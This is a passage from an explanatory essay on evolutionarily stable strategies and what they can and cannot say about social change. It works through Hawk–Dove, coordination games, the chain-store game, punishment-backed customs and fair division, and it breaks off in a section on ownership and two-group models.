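# Evolutionarily stable strategies in human social life: what the analysis can and cannot say about social change

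## What an evolutionarily stable strategy is

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a way of behaving that does better than any rare alternative once nearly everyone in a population behaves that way. A strategy here is any rule for acting in a given kind of encounter, such as hitting back if hit. Those who follow the rule may have inherited, copied or learned it without thinking about it. Biologists developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. Social scientists and philosophers later applied it to people to explain status signals, respect for property, rank, and customs that leave one group with the smaller share.

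Suppose some of those explanations are right, and a custom persists because anyone who drops it alone does worse. Then a new technology or a change in the economy reduces the benefit of following it. The balance may only shift, so that somewhat fewer people follow the custom, for the same reasons as before. It may turn into a different kind of balance. Or the population may leave it for another one, possibly one that was available all along. Telling these cases apart requires care with the word "stable", which has a much narrower meaning here than in everyday use.

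### From sex ratios to animal fights

The reasoning behind evolutionarily stable strategies began with the ratio of sons to daughters. Hamilton (1967), a geneticist, restated an argument by the statistician R. A. Fisher. If fewer males than females are born, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents disposed to have sons have more grandchildren. Sons then become more common, and the advantage fades as the numbers even out. This is a game in the mathematical sense because the success of each parent's strategy depends on what other parents do.

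Hamilton then considered parasitic insects whose young mate with one another on the host that fed them. Brothers compete for the same few females, and he found that when n mothers share a host, the "unbeatable" proportion of sons is roughly (n − 1)/2n, or about a quarter for two mothers. He avoided calling this the optimum, because two mothers who each bore almost no sons would score 2 each on his scale of fitness, compared with 1.5 each if both bore a quarter sons. But either of them could then get 2.5 by switching to a quarter sons.

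In 1970, as Sigmund recounts in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2005), an American named George Price sent the journal *Nature* a manuscript arguing that animals hold back in combat because an opponent might retaliate. Price had no formal training in biology and was living in London on his savings. The referee was John Maynard Smith, an aircraft engineer turned biologist. In Web of Stories' *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*, recorded in 1997, he recalled that he liked the argument but that the manuscript, at 50 pages, was far too long to print. He spent three months in Chicago learning enough game theory to express the argument mathematically, discovered that Price had never published, and went to find him.

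Maynard Smith's account of who deserved credit for the concept changed somewhat over time. In a 1972 book of essays, he wrote that the credit "should go to Dr Price and not to me", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*. By 1997, in Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price*, he credited himself with the game theory and the definition, and Price with the point about retaliation.

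In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles. An animal gained 60 points for a win and lost 100 for a serious injury. "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics. "Mouse" never used them and fled from opponents that did. "Retaliator" kept to harmless tactics unless attacked. In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest and a Mouse +19.5, so selection would work against all-out fighting. Maynard Smith and Price could therefore explain restraint by how well individuals did for themselves, without the usual assumption that it protected the species.

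### The two conditions

Write E(S, T) for the average payoff to someone who plays S against someone who plays T. In biology the payoff is offspring; in social models it may be money, esteem or some other measure of success. Strategy S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of these holds:

1. E(S, S) > E(T, S)
2. E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

While T is rare, almost everyone's opponent plays S, so the outcome depends mainly on how each strategy does against S. If S does better, T dies out. If they tie, the few meetings with T-players decide the outcome, and S is stable only if it does better against T than T does against itself. Without this second condition, T-players could accumulate by chance until they met each other often enough to benefit.

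The better-known Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a weaker condition than an ESS. It is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by changing alone, though a player who changes may do exactly as well as before. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simple example. Two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, and 1 each in every other case. A population in which everyone chooses the second option is at a Nash equilibrium, because a lone deviator still gets 1. But the second option is not an ESS, because deviators do as well against it as everyone else does, and they earn 2 when they meet each other.

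Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when everybody plays it, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. A strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates alone does worse, is always evolutionarily stable.

Maynard Smith and Price seem to have overlooked the clause about ties when they counted Retaliator as an ESS "since no other strategy does better", while noting that Mouse does equally well. In their results, a Mouse among Retaliators scores 29.0, the same as a Retaliator, and both also score 29.0 against a Mouse. Retaliator therefore fails the definition they printed one page later. Mice can spread by drift, and they calculated that once Mice pass 7% of the population, a more provocative version of Retaliator takes over. This does not affect their main argument, which was against Hawk.

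Some games have no ESS. The standard example is Rock–Paper–Scissors. Alexander's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes a close parallel in male side-blotched lizards, whose three types rise and fall in frequency in turn. Orange-throated males hold large territories but lose matings to yellow-throated males, which look like females and sneak in. Blue-throated males guard small territories well enough to keep yellow-throated males out, but they lose ground to orange-throated males.

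### Hawks and Doves

The textbook example strips the 1973 contest down to two strategies. Maynard Smith took the names from the politics of the Vietnam War, as he explained in Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*. Two individuals want a resource of value V. A Hawk attacks and keeps going until hurt or until the other leaves; a Dove leaves when attacked. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or of suffering an injury that costs C. Two Doves share. With V = 12 and C = 18 the payoffs are:

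| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A Hawk earns** | (12 − 18)/2 = −3 | 12 |
| **A Dove earns** | 0 | 12/2 = 6 |

Neither strategy is stable on its own. Among Doves, a lone Hawk gets 12 while everyone else gets 6. Among Hawks, a lone Dove gets nothing, which is better than the −3 that Hawks average against each other. If a share p of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk averages −3p + 12(1 − p), or 12 − 15p, and a Dove averages 6 − 6p. The two are equal at p = 2/3. Hawks do better and become more common when p is below 2/3, and Doves do when it is above. In general, the equilibrium share of Hawks is V/C, as long as the loss from injury, C, is greater than the value of the prize, V.

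This is a mixed equilibrium, and its stability depends on the second condition because every strategy earns 2 against a population with two-thirds Hawks, so the first condition never holds. The resident strategy, which plays Hawk two times in three, earns 10 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 6 against another Dove. It earns −2 against a Hawk, while a Hawk earns −3 against another Hawk. If an intruder plays Hawk with probability q, the resident earns 9(2/3 − q)² more against the intruder than the intruder earns against its own kind. This difference is positive unless q = 2/3, which is the resident strategy.

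(One Hawk facing one Dove is also a Nash equilibrium. It is no use to a population whose members have no way of telling which of them should be the Dove.)

A stable equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than they would be otherwise. Here everyone averages 2, whereas everyone would average 6 if all were Doves. The difference is due to injuries, because four meetings in nine are between two Hawks, and one of them loses 18 each time. Yet nobody can improve matters by changing strategy alone, and the first Hawk to appear in a population of Doves could easily exploit them.

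In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) analysed a contest in which whoever waits longer wins. In the stable state, individuals give up at widely varying times, and their average gain is zero because they lose as much by waiting as they gain from the prize. The group would do best if everyone gave up after a very short random time. So showing that a human custom is an ESS is no evidence that it benefits the people who keep it.

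### How a population moves

The two conditions describe a resting place and leave out how a population gets there. For that, most models use the replicator equation, which the mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed in 1978. In its simplest form it is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(W_H - \overline{W})$$

where p is the share of Hawks, W_H is what a Hawk earns on average and W̄ is the average over everybody. A strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

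In the version with separate generations, a strategy's new share is its old share times its payoff divided by the average payoff. Suppose one-third of the population are Hawks and every individual has a base of 10 points, so that no total goes below zero. A Hawk earns 12 − 5 = 7 points from contests, for a total of 17, and a Dove earns 6 − 2 = 4, for a total of 14. The average is 15, so the new share of Hawks is 1/3 × 17/15, or about 37.8%. Another step raises it to roughly 42%, and the gains shrink as the share approaches two-thirds. A population that starts at 90% Hawks comes down to the same share.

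The average contest payoff falls steadily from 5 to 2, even though each Hawk does better than the Doves around it at every step.

The replicator equation cannot introduce a new strategy, because it multiplies each strategy's growth by its current share, and a strategy that nobody plays has a share of zero. Under the equation, a population of pure Doves stays that way until a Hawk arrives from outside.

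### Two stable customs

In Hawk–Dove, every population containing both types moves toward the same equilibrium. Many social situations are different, and the simplest model for them is a coordination game. Two people each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get 4 each; if both choose B, they get 3 each; and if they choose differently, they get nothing. A and B might be two technical standards, or two ideas of the proper age to marry.

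A and B are both evolutionarily stable by the first condition, because a deviator gets 0 instead of 4 where everyone plays A, and 0 instead of 3 where everyone plays B. Let x be the share of people choosing A. Choosing A earns 4x on average and choosing B earns 3(1 − x), and these are equal at x = 3/7, about 43%. Above that share, A pays better and spreads until everyone uses it, and below it the same happens with B. The population split at exactly 3/7 is also a Nash equilibrium, but an unstable one, since a few extra people choosing either option are enough to tip the population toward it.

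An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population ends up at that equilibrium. Here the basin of A covers everything above 3/7 and the basin of B everything below. Maynard Smith wrote in 1974 that "a population would evolve to a different ESS according to its initial composition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the size of a basin as a measure of how likely its outcome is. That works if every starting point is equally likely, which is a strange assumption for a human population because its starting point depends on its history.

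An equilibrium of this sort is a convention. It is one of several possible equilibria, and it persists because each person does best by doing what the others do. Animals may have conventions too. Maynard Smith proved that contestants could settle a dispute by an arbitrary cue unrelated to who would win a fight, that the opposite rule would be just as stable, and that whichever rule came first would persist.

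In the game above, a population at B can stay there, with each person getting 3, even if everyone knows that A would give them 4, because the first person to switch gets nothing. Moving to A requires more than three-sevenths of the population to switch at about the same time, or a change in the payoffs. In Hawk–Dove, by contrast, if a campaign persuaded half the Hawks to become Doves, fighting would bring a higher payoff than before, and the population would drift back to two-thirds Hawks. In the coordination game, a large enough shift lasts after the campaign ends. The term "stable" correctly describes both customs but leaves out this difference, which a reformer would most want to know about.

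### Genes, imitation and learning

Neither condition specifies how strategies spread, and there are three main ways.

With genetic inheritance, the payoff is the number of offspring, and change takes generations. Maynard Smith pointed out the advantage that food, injury and mates can all be measured on one scale, because each affects reproduction. He contrasted this with the difficulty of putting money and the risk of death on a single scale for human players.

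Imitation can produce the same mathematics without genes. Suppose each person occasionally picks someone else at random and compares their latest payoffs. If the other person did better, the observer copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag proved in 1998, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that this rule yields the replicator equation for the population. The payoff here is whatever people notice and want, such as wealth or standing, and change can take weeks or years. A strategy can spread this way even if it lowers the number of children people have.

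The third route is individual learning, in which people adjust to their own experience or work out a good reply to what others are doing. Nash described something like this in his 1949 thesis, in a passage that Sigmund quotes, where he supposed that participants "accumulate empirical information" and need not understand the whole game. Unlike an imitator, a learner who considers all the options can take up a strategy that nobody around them is using. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed in 2011 that under some sensible-looking learning rules, a strategy can survive in the long run even though another would do better in every situation. The replicator equation, by contrast, eliminates such a strategy, provided every strategy is present at the start.

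Most applications to human society rely on imitation and learning. The introduction to a 2014 colloquium on Darwinian thinking in the social sciences, *In the light of evolution VIII*, describes how social scientists kept the theory's tools but replaced differential reproduction with these faster processes. This is reasonable, but it makes the rule by which people change their strategies part of the theory. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, caution that people in experiments revise their strategies quite differently from the way most models assume. The way a strategy is passed on also affects how quickly it can change. A technology that appeared thirty years ago has had almost no time to alter a genetic disposition, whereas a copied habit could have spread and disappeared twice in that time.

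### One person who varies, or people who differ

"Two-thirds Hawks" can describe two different societies. Either every person fights in two-thirds of their contests and yields in the rest, or two-thirds of the people always fight and the others never do. Maynard Smith and Price allowed for both in 1973, describing a population that contains either different genetic types or individuals who vary their behaviour from contest to contest. Theorists sometimes reserve the term "evolutionarily stable strategy" for the first case and call the second an evolutionarily stable *state* of the population.

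With random meetings, the two societies have the same number of fights and the same average payoff of 2. An observer therefore could not tell them apart by counting fights, and would have to follow the same individuals through many encounters. The societies would also change differently if the stable share of Hawks fell from two-thirds to one-half. In the first, everyone would fight somewhat less often. In the second, one Hawk in four would become a Dove or be replaced by one, while the other three behaved as before.

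## What a proof of stability leaves open

Once someone has written down the strategies and payoffs, proving that a behaviour is an ESS usually takes a few lines of algebra. Working out what the proof implies about a real population is much harder. The philosophers of science Huttegger and Zollman (2010) separate these tasks in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*. They criticise what they call "ESS methodology", which is to describe a situation as a game, find the game's ESSs, and treat those as the possible outcomes of evolution. They don't object to the ESS concept itself, which is only a definition.

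Few people recommend this procedure outright. Maynard Smith cautioned against using it everywhere, though he relied on it himself in some cases. Huttegger and Zollman mention a 2005 book on animal communication that refers only to ESS results in its survey of signalling between relatives. They don't fault the book for this, because the literature contained very little else.

### What the proof does establish

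The method is popular because it gives general results with little work. Every ESS has a uniform invasion barrier, a threshold share below which any single kind of newcomer does worse than the residents. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts close enough to an ESS moves back to it. Huttegger and Zollman add that the same holds for a whole class of "monotone" dynamics, in which one strategy grows faster than another exactly when its payoff is higher. A modeller therefore doesn't need to know how quickly people copy success, as long as greater success means faster spread.

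In Hawk–Dove, where every mixed population ends up at the same balance, anyone who has found the ESS has found the outcome.

Many social situations involve two distinct roles, such as owner and intruder or parent and child. The economist Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that the ESSs of games with such roles correspond exactly to their strict Nash equilibria. This makes the ESSs easy to find, but it also means that a state is not an ESS if even one alternative strategy does equally well there, however long a population might stay in that state.

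### Stable and hard to reach

The ESS test covers only rare newcomers, so it gives no information about populations far from the equilibrium. Suppose two people get 1 each if both choose A, 99 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. A is an ESS, because a lone deviator gets 0 instead of 1. But if a share x of the population chooses A, then A earns x on average and B earns 99(1 − x), so A does better only when x is above 99%. If the strategy that earns more spreads, a population will settle on A only if more than 99% of its members choose A at the start.

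In this example, the modeller can at least tell from the second ESS that something is missing. Maynard Smith said biologists must study "change as well as constancy" when a game has no ESS or more than one. Huttegger and Zollman (2013), in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, discuss a begging game in which the modeller has no such sign, because honest, costly signalling is the only ESS. Yet in some versions of the game, fewer than 20% of randomly chosen starting populations reached it.

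They conclude that the standard explanation of why honesty lasts may be wrong. Biologists had explained it by the cost of the signal, but in the same model that cost makes honesty unlikely to evolve in the first place. The argument is good as long as the model's random starting points reasonably represent where real populations began. It doesn't apply to a population that began near honest signalling for some unrelated reason.

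Some behaviour varies by degree, such as how much to spend on a wedding. An amount can be impossible to displace once everyone spends it, yet a population that changes in small steps may be unable to reach it. Theorists therefore ask separately whether a strategy is "convergence stable", meaning that from any nearby starting point, strategies successively closer to it can spread.

### Threats that nobody tests

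States that fail the ESS test can also persist. An example is the market-entry or "chain-store" game, which Selten published in 1978. A newcomer decides whether to enter a market that a chain store has to itself. If the newcomer enters, the chain either fights or shares the market. These payoffs follow the order that Selten assumed:

| | Newcomer earns | Chain earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer stays out** | 1 | 4 |
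| **Newcomer enters, chain shares** | 2 | 2 |
| **Newcomer enters, chain fights** | 0 | 0 |

"Enter" and "share" form a strict Nash equilibrium, since either side would lose by changing alone. "Stay out" and "fight" also form a Nash equilibrium. The newcomer would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and if it stays out, the chain gets 4 whatever it plans to do. Selten rejected this equilibrium because the threat to fight isn't credible. A chain that faced a newcomer would earn more by sharing. The equilibrium also fails the ESS test, because fighting and sharing earn the same when nobody enters.

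Now suppose there are many newcomers and many chains, and successful strategies spread within each group. Let x be the share of newcomers who enter and y the share of chains that would fight. Entering earns 2(1 − y) on average and staying out earns 1, so entry spreads only if fewer than half the chains would fight. Chains that would fight earn less on average than chains that would share, and the difference is 2x. When entry is rare, this difference is tiny, so fighters decline very slowly.

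Start with 10% of newcomers entering and 90% of chains ready to fight. Entrants average only 0.2, so entry dwindles. The fighters dwindle as well, but the entrants disappear first. Under the replicator equation, the quantity

$$\frac{(1-x)^2}{y(1-y)}$$

stays constant as the two shares change. It equals 9 at the start, so by the time x has fallen to zero, y is about 87%. Nothing pushes the population anywhere after that, because the fighters never have to fight. With these payoffs, about 11% of all possible starting points lead to a market without entry, and the others lead to entry and sharing.

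"Stay out, fight" is neutrally stable. A neutrally stable strategy is defined like an ESS, except that a newcomer that ties with the residents in the first comparison may also tie in the second. A rare newcomer therefore can't take over, but it may survive alongside the residents. A population that starts near a neutrally stable state stays near it but doesn't necessarily return to it.

Repeated failed challenges can wear down this kind of stability even if no payoff changes. Suppose that 1% of newcomers enter, do badly and give up, and that another 1% try some time later. Each wave reduces the share of chains that would fight, at first by about 0.3 percentage points. If that share starts at 87%, the arrangement would seem solid through forty waves, but the forty-first would bring the share below half before fading, and entry would then spread through the whole population.

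Huttegger and Zollman expect such states to be common wherever one person acts after seeing what another has done, since a plan for a situation that never arises doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Many human threats are plans of this kind. But Huttegger and Zollman advise against simply replacing the search for ESSs with a search for neutrally stable strategies, because in a game where all strategies earn the same payoff, every strategy would be neutrally stable and the population would drift among them.

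The ESS test and the dynamics can give opposite results. Fighting is weakly dominated by sharing, meaning it never does better and sometimes does worse. A weakly dominated strategy can never be an ESS. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found games in which the replicator equation almost always leads to an outcome that includes a weakly dominated strategy.

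### Populations that never settle

Maynard Smith knew of no realistic biological case without an ESS. Biologists have since found a Rock–Paper–Scissors pattern in toxin-producing bacteria as well as in the side-blotched lizards. Communication could in principle also keep changing without settling. In a 2012 model by the philosopher Elliott Wagner, a sender and a receiver never want the same response, so an equilibrium analysis predicts that they won't communicate. Under the replicator equation, however, partial communication repeatedly appears and breaks down in a chaotic pattern.

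The outcome can also depend on who meets whom. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so defection is the only ESS, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Robert May put players on a square grid and let them play only with their neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what happens on such a grid when two cooperators get 1.1 each, two defectors get 0.1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing. If a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2.8, defection takes over within six generations. If that defector gets 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexist, and the population eventually alternates between two patterns. Another set of payoffs, in which that defector gets 1.61, produces patches of cooperation and defection that invade each other endlessly. Defection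 takes over, as an ESS analysis would predict, only in the first of these three cases.

### Punishment and the surplus of equilibria

When people deal with each other repeatedly, the usual problem is that there are too many equilibria. Suppose two partners earn 10 a day together and 1 each apart. Any split that gives both of them more than 1 can last if each would end the partnership when the other demanded more, and if both expect the partnership to continue for long enough. There are infinitely many such splits, and all are efficient because they divide the full 10. The economist Binmore (2006) argues that norms of fairness evolved as a way to select one of the efficient equilibria of a repeated game. If he is right, the repeated game explains why people need some norm but not which one they have.

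Punishment can make still more customs stable, including ones that help nobody. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in a 1992 article, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In a hypothetical village of 50 people, a custom costs each person 10 a year. If anyone neglects it, each of the other 49 makes that person 1 worse off, perhaps by refusing to help at harvest. Neglecting the custom then saves 10 and costs 49. The calculation is the same whether the custom is clearing a shared ditch or burning part of the crop, because it doesn't include any benefit from the custom.

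The custom is vulnerable because it depends on the villagers' willingness to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that if punishing leaves the punisher worse off, people who obey the custom but leave the punishing to others can take advantage of those who do it. One solution is for the villagers to punish failures to punish too. Someone who lets an offender off to avoid a little trouble then risks losing up to 49. But while everyone obeys, nobody finds out who would really punish, so the custom has the same problem as the market that no one enters.

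These results make a proof of stability much less informative. If punishment could have stabilised the opposite custom equally well, the proof helps to explain why the village's custom lasts, but not why the village has that custom rather than the opposite one.

Boyd and Richerson answer that groups with harmful customs lose out to groups with better ones. In *From fitness to utility*, an account of how to model human choice, the philosopher Sterelny agrees that this may have happened among small traditional societies, though the importance of such group selection is controversial. This process requires many groups that differ from one another but are fairly uniform internally. Modern societies are few, large and internally varied, so Sterelny doubts that competition between them still eliminates bad norms effectively. A harmful custom can therefore survive today without having a hidden benefit.

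### What people are trying to get

The analysis so far takes the payoffs as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that models of culture often use money, land or slices of cake instead of offspring, which works if people always want more of the thing and one person's amount can be compared with another's. These conditions hold in only a small part of social life. Utility, which measures how well an outcome satisfies a person's preferences, is more general, but the standard theory of utility assumes people far more rational than the people in evolutionary models.

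*A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (Volkov, 2026) cites several works, including a 2001 article by the economist Robert Sugden, that criticize economists' borrowing from biology because utility differs from fitness. An animal with more offspring spreads its inherited strategy through them, but a person with satisfied preferences doesn't automatically cause anyone else to behave the same way.

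Imitation can link a strategy's payoff to its spread, because people who copy the successful make successful strategies more common. But this works only if the payoff is something other people can observe, such as a large herd or a good marriage, rather than private contentment.

A modeller also cannot explain a custom by adding it to people's preferences. Sterelny gives the example of the preference for sons in East Asia, which persists even where women are scarce. A model in which parents get a high payoff from having boys would reproduce their behaviour but explain nothing, because the preference itself needs explaining. This would be true even if there were independent evidence that parents feel this way. Norms can appear in the payoffs only if the modeller has a separate account of where they came from and why they last.

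Sterelny nevertheless defends using both kinds of payoff, for different societies. Women among the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa, want things like well-fed children rather than the most surviving grandchildren, but getting what they want tends to increase their fitness. In small societies, children learn skills and values mostly from their parents and their parents' close associates, so values that seriously reduce the number of descendants tend to die out. In large societies, children learn their values from many other people. Adults may still be good at getting what they want, but what they want no longer reliably serves reproduction. Sterelny offers this as a hypothesis, and it is plausible. It implies that a payoff measured in children may suit a foraging band but be useless for explaining consumption in a modern city.

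### The phenotypic gambit

Biologists seldom know the genes behind the behaviour they model. They usually assume that offspring inherit their parents' strategy and that every plausible alternative has arisen often enough for selection to test it. Alan Grafen named this the "phenotypic gambit" in 1984. It can fail if, for instance, the most successful form of an animal needs two different versions of a gene. Its offspring will then vary, so a population made up only of that form can't last.

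Applying the gambit to people means ignoring how they learn. Sterelny contrasts humans with salmon that breed once and die. That strategy suits dangerous rivers, where a fish is unlikely to survive for a second attempt, and it arose because selection removed the alternatives over many generations. Salmon in a safe stream would probably still breed once and die, whereas people would notice that the stream was safe. The same mathematics can describe both species, but their behaviour fits their surroundings for different reasons and would change at very different speeds.

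Boyd, Richerson and their colleagues used models to answer another possible objection, that learning is too inaccurate to preserve a strategy. In these models, repetition makes up for bad lessons. If each lesson succeeds four times in five, three independent lessons all fail less than once in a hundred times. A population can therefore keep a complicated technique even though individual teachers and pupils are unreliable.

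This is a good defence of treating culture as a kind of inheritance, but the pattern of learning still matters. A custom that reduces family size will have difficulty spreading if children copy only their parents, but it may spread widely if everybody copies a childless celebrity. Experiments can show whom people copy and when, which an analysis of payoffs alone cannot.

### How to get a fair division

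Another objection is that evolutionary stories about people are too easy to invent. In 1985 the philosopher Philip Kitcher criticised sociobiologists for ignoring people's surroundings and development. D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, give an example from the biologist Richard Alexander. In some societies a child's maternal uncle provides much of its support. Alexander suggested that this happens where men are unsure which children are theirs, so that a mother's brother is on average more closely related to her child than her husband is. He didn't explain how this difference in relatedness would lead anyone to set up the arrangement.

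Kitcher was gentler with game theorists, who could argue that the details of the route don't matter if many routes lead to the same behaviour. D'Arms and colleagues accept this defence in principle and propose three tests for it. The game must represent situations that people often faced, the result must hold when the assumptions change, and the model must allow for different mechanisms, such as genes, imitation or reasoning.

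They applied these tests to Skyrms's explanation of why people divide things equally. Two players each demand a share of a cake. Both get what they demanded if the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, and otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose the possible demands are a third, a half and two-thirds. A population in which everyone demands half is stable, but so is one in which half the people are modest and demand a third, and the other half are greedy and demand two-thirds. Everyone in the second population gets a third of a cake on average, and two greedy people waste the whole cake whenever they meet. In simulations with ten slices and all eleven possible demands, Skyrms found that equal division evolved about 62% of the time.

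He then assumed that people were somewhat more likely than chance to meet others with the same strategy. With a correlation of 0.2, equal division became almost certain. D'Arms and colleagues asked why everybody would tend to meet their own kind. People who demand half benefit from meeting one another. But modest people always get their third, so they have no reason to care whom they meet, and greedy people do best by avoiding one another.

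A short calculation bears out their objection. Start with the mixture of modest and greedy people, add one or two who demand half, and see whether they earn more than the third of a cake (0.33) that everyone else averages:

| Who meets whom (correlation 0.2) | Modest share of the mixture | Those demanding half earn | Can equal division spread from here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets at random (no correlation) | 1/2 | 0.25 | No |
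| Everyone tends to meet their own kind | 5/8 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Only people who demand half do so | 1/2 | 0.30 | No |
| They do so, and greedy people avoid each other | 3/8 | 0.25 | No |

Skyrms's near-certainty therefore depends on greedy people meeting each other more often, against their own interests. In the simulations by D'Arms and colleagues, the basin of the unequal mixture was about 67% larger when greedy people could avoid each other than when only the equal dividers could choose whom they met. Adding a penalty for being choosy enlarged it by roughly another 13%.

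The details of the dynamics strongly affect which of the two stable states a population will reach. Skyrms had argued that these details are unimportant, because anyone who departs from equal division does worse under any rule that favours higher payoffs, but that is true of a population that already divides equally.

A better reply comes from Skyrms and the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander, who built models in which people bargain with their neighbours and copy those who do well. Neighbours become similar because they copy each other, so the modeller no longer has to assume the correlation. Equal division again tends to prevail, and Volkov obtains the same result on simulated social networks. But this reply makes an empirical assumption of its own, that people bargained mainly with those they also imitated.

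### Unrealistic models and what they explain

Some critics think that such models add nothing even when they work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that how a custom began is a question for historians and archaeologists, and that anyone can see without a model that it persists. They also argue that showing how it could have arisen is not very interesting when everyone already knows that it did.

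Sterelny's partial answer is that a model exactly describes an imaginary system and is useful when that system resembles the real one in the ways that matter. People in a real dilemma rarely choose at the same moment or know all the consequences. Models of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are still valuable, partly because the cases where they fail make it clear that cooperation in a large group needs a different explanation from cooperation between two people.

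The critics' argument also leaves out questions about change. Records that a custom has lasted for three hundred years don't show whether converting half its followers would lead to a relapse, as in Hawk–Dove, or to lasting change, as in a coordination game. Models predict different outcomes for the two cases, and observers can check which prediction is right.

A harder problem is that the models represent behaviour but not feelings. D'Arms complained in 2000 that people in Skyrms's model don't need guilt, because noticing that they earn less is enough to make them behave fairly. By 2007 J. McKenzie Alexander doubted whether models of this kind, including his own, could capture morality at all. Volkov replies that modellers can choose a definite account of morality, in which morality rests on emotions and emotions are defined by what they do, and then build those emotions into the model.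 A model with only material payoffs could predict change too early, because people who would feel guilty about dropping a custom may keep to it after the material reward has gone.

### Before an ESS explains a custom

Suppose a researcher claims that lavish funerals in some town are an ESS because families who economise lose standing. The researcher first needs evidence of that loss other than the lavish spending, which is what the claim is meant to explain. One example would be families receiving fewer offers of marriage or credit after a cheap funeral.

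The proof also covers only the alternatives that the researcher thought of. If the model contains only lavish and cheap funerals, the proof can't rule out a family giving the same money to a school and gaining just as much respect. It can't rule out twenty families agreeing on a spending limit either, because the ESS test covers only rare deviators. The researcher should find out whether families decide by copying a respected household or by working out the consequences. If the evidence doesn't favour one, the researcher should check that the result holds under both rules.

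Researchers still need to establish how the town could have reached this equilibrium. Old accounts of funerals might show that it started inside the equilibrium's basin of attraction, or the basin might be so large that the starting point hardly matters. Researchers should also look for families who did economise and find out what happened to them. If there are none, the penalty may be real, or it may be a threat that nobody has tested for generations.

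Finally, the explanation has to do better than its rivals. Perhaps families spend so much because they are grieving and can afford it. One test would be what happens if young people begin to find work and spouses in a distant city, where nobody knows how their grandparents were buried. Spending should fall if the funerals are about standing, but stay much the same if they are about grief.

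## Models of rank, ownership and unequal bargains

Lasting inequality can arise in a model even if everyone is equally strong and skilled. Sometimes it requires only that two people in a dispute can see some difference between them, and that everybody expects that difference to settle who gives way. Ownership is the most familiar example.

### Ownership as a tie-breaker

Return to the Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 12 and an injury that costs 18, but suppose that one contestant always got there first. Call that one the owner and the other the intruder, and let everybody be the owner in half their contests. Owners fight no better than intruders and want the prize no more. Maynard Smith gave the name "Bourgeois" to the strategy of fighting as an owner and yielding as an intruder. The reverse rule is to yield as an owner and fight as an intruder. The average payoffs to the strategy on the left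 are:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois | Against the reverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 12 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Bourgeois** | −1.5 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| **Reverse rule** | −1.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 6 |

Two Bourgeois players never fight, so each gets 12 as the owner and 0 as the intruder, an average of 6. A Hawk among them also gets 12 as the owner, but as the intruder it fights and averages −3, for an overall average of 4.5. Bourgeois is therefore an ESS by the first condition, and so is the reverse rule.

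The old balance of two-thirds Hawks is no longer stable. A Bourgeois player averages 2 against that population, the same as the residents. But Bourgeois players average 6 against each other, while residents average 4 against them, so Bourgeois can spread.

In a population that contains only Bourgeois and the reverse rule, whichever strategy more than half the players follow takes over. The model therefore doesn't explain why respect for owners would be more common than its opposite, probably because it treats every contest as separate. In a series of contests under the reverse rule, whoever won a field would become its owner and have to hand it to the next arrival, so there would be little point in winning it.

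The ESS test was designed for genetic mutations. In *Games in the Philosophy of Biology*, O'Connor suggests treating experiments as the cultural equivalent, with people going back to their old behavior if a new one leaves them worse off. In this model, someone who tried seizing other people's property would go back to respecting it, as long as an injury would harm them more than the property would benefit them. If injuries did less harm than that, intruders would gain by fighting. The rule also fails when ownership is unclear, because two people who both think they are the owner will both fight.

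Bourgeois gives everyone the same average payoff if everyone is the owner equally often, but it protects unequal property just as well. Someone who is the owner in 90% of contests averages 10.8, while someone who is the owner in 10% averages 1.2. The poorer person still does best by yielding, since fighting an owner brings an average loss of 3. The model predicts that owners will keep what they have, but it doesn't explain why they are the owners.

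### Two groups that meet only each other

Now remove ownership and divide people into two groups whose members only ever meet the other group, as buyers meet sellers. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of Hawks in the two groups. A member of group 1 earns 6 − 9s₂ more by playing Hawk than by playing Dove, and a member of group 2 earns 6 − 9s₁ more. The replicator equations are

$$\frac{ds_1}{dt}=s_1(1-s_1)(6-9s_2), \qquad \frac{ds_2}{dt}=s_2(1-s_2)(6-9s_1)$$

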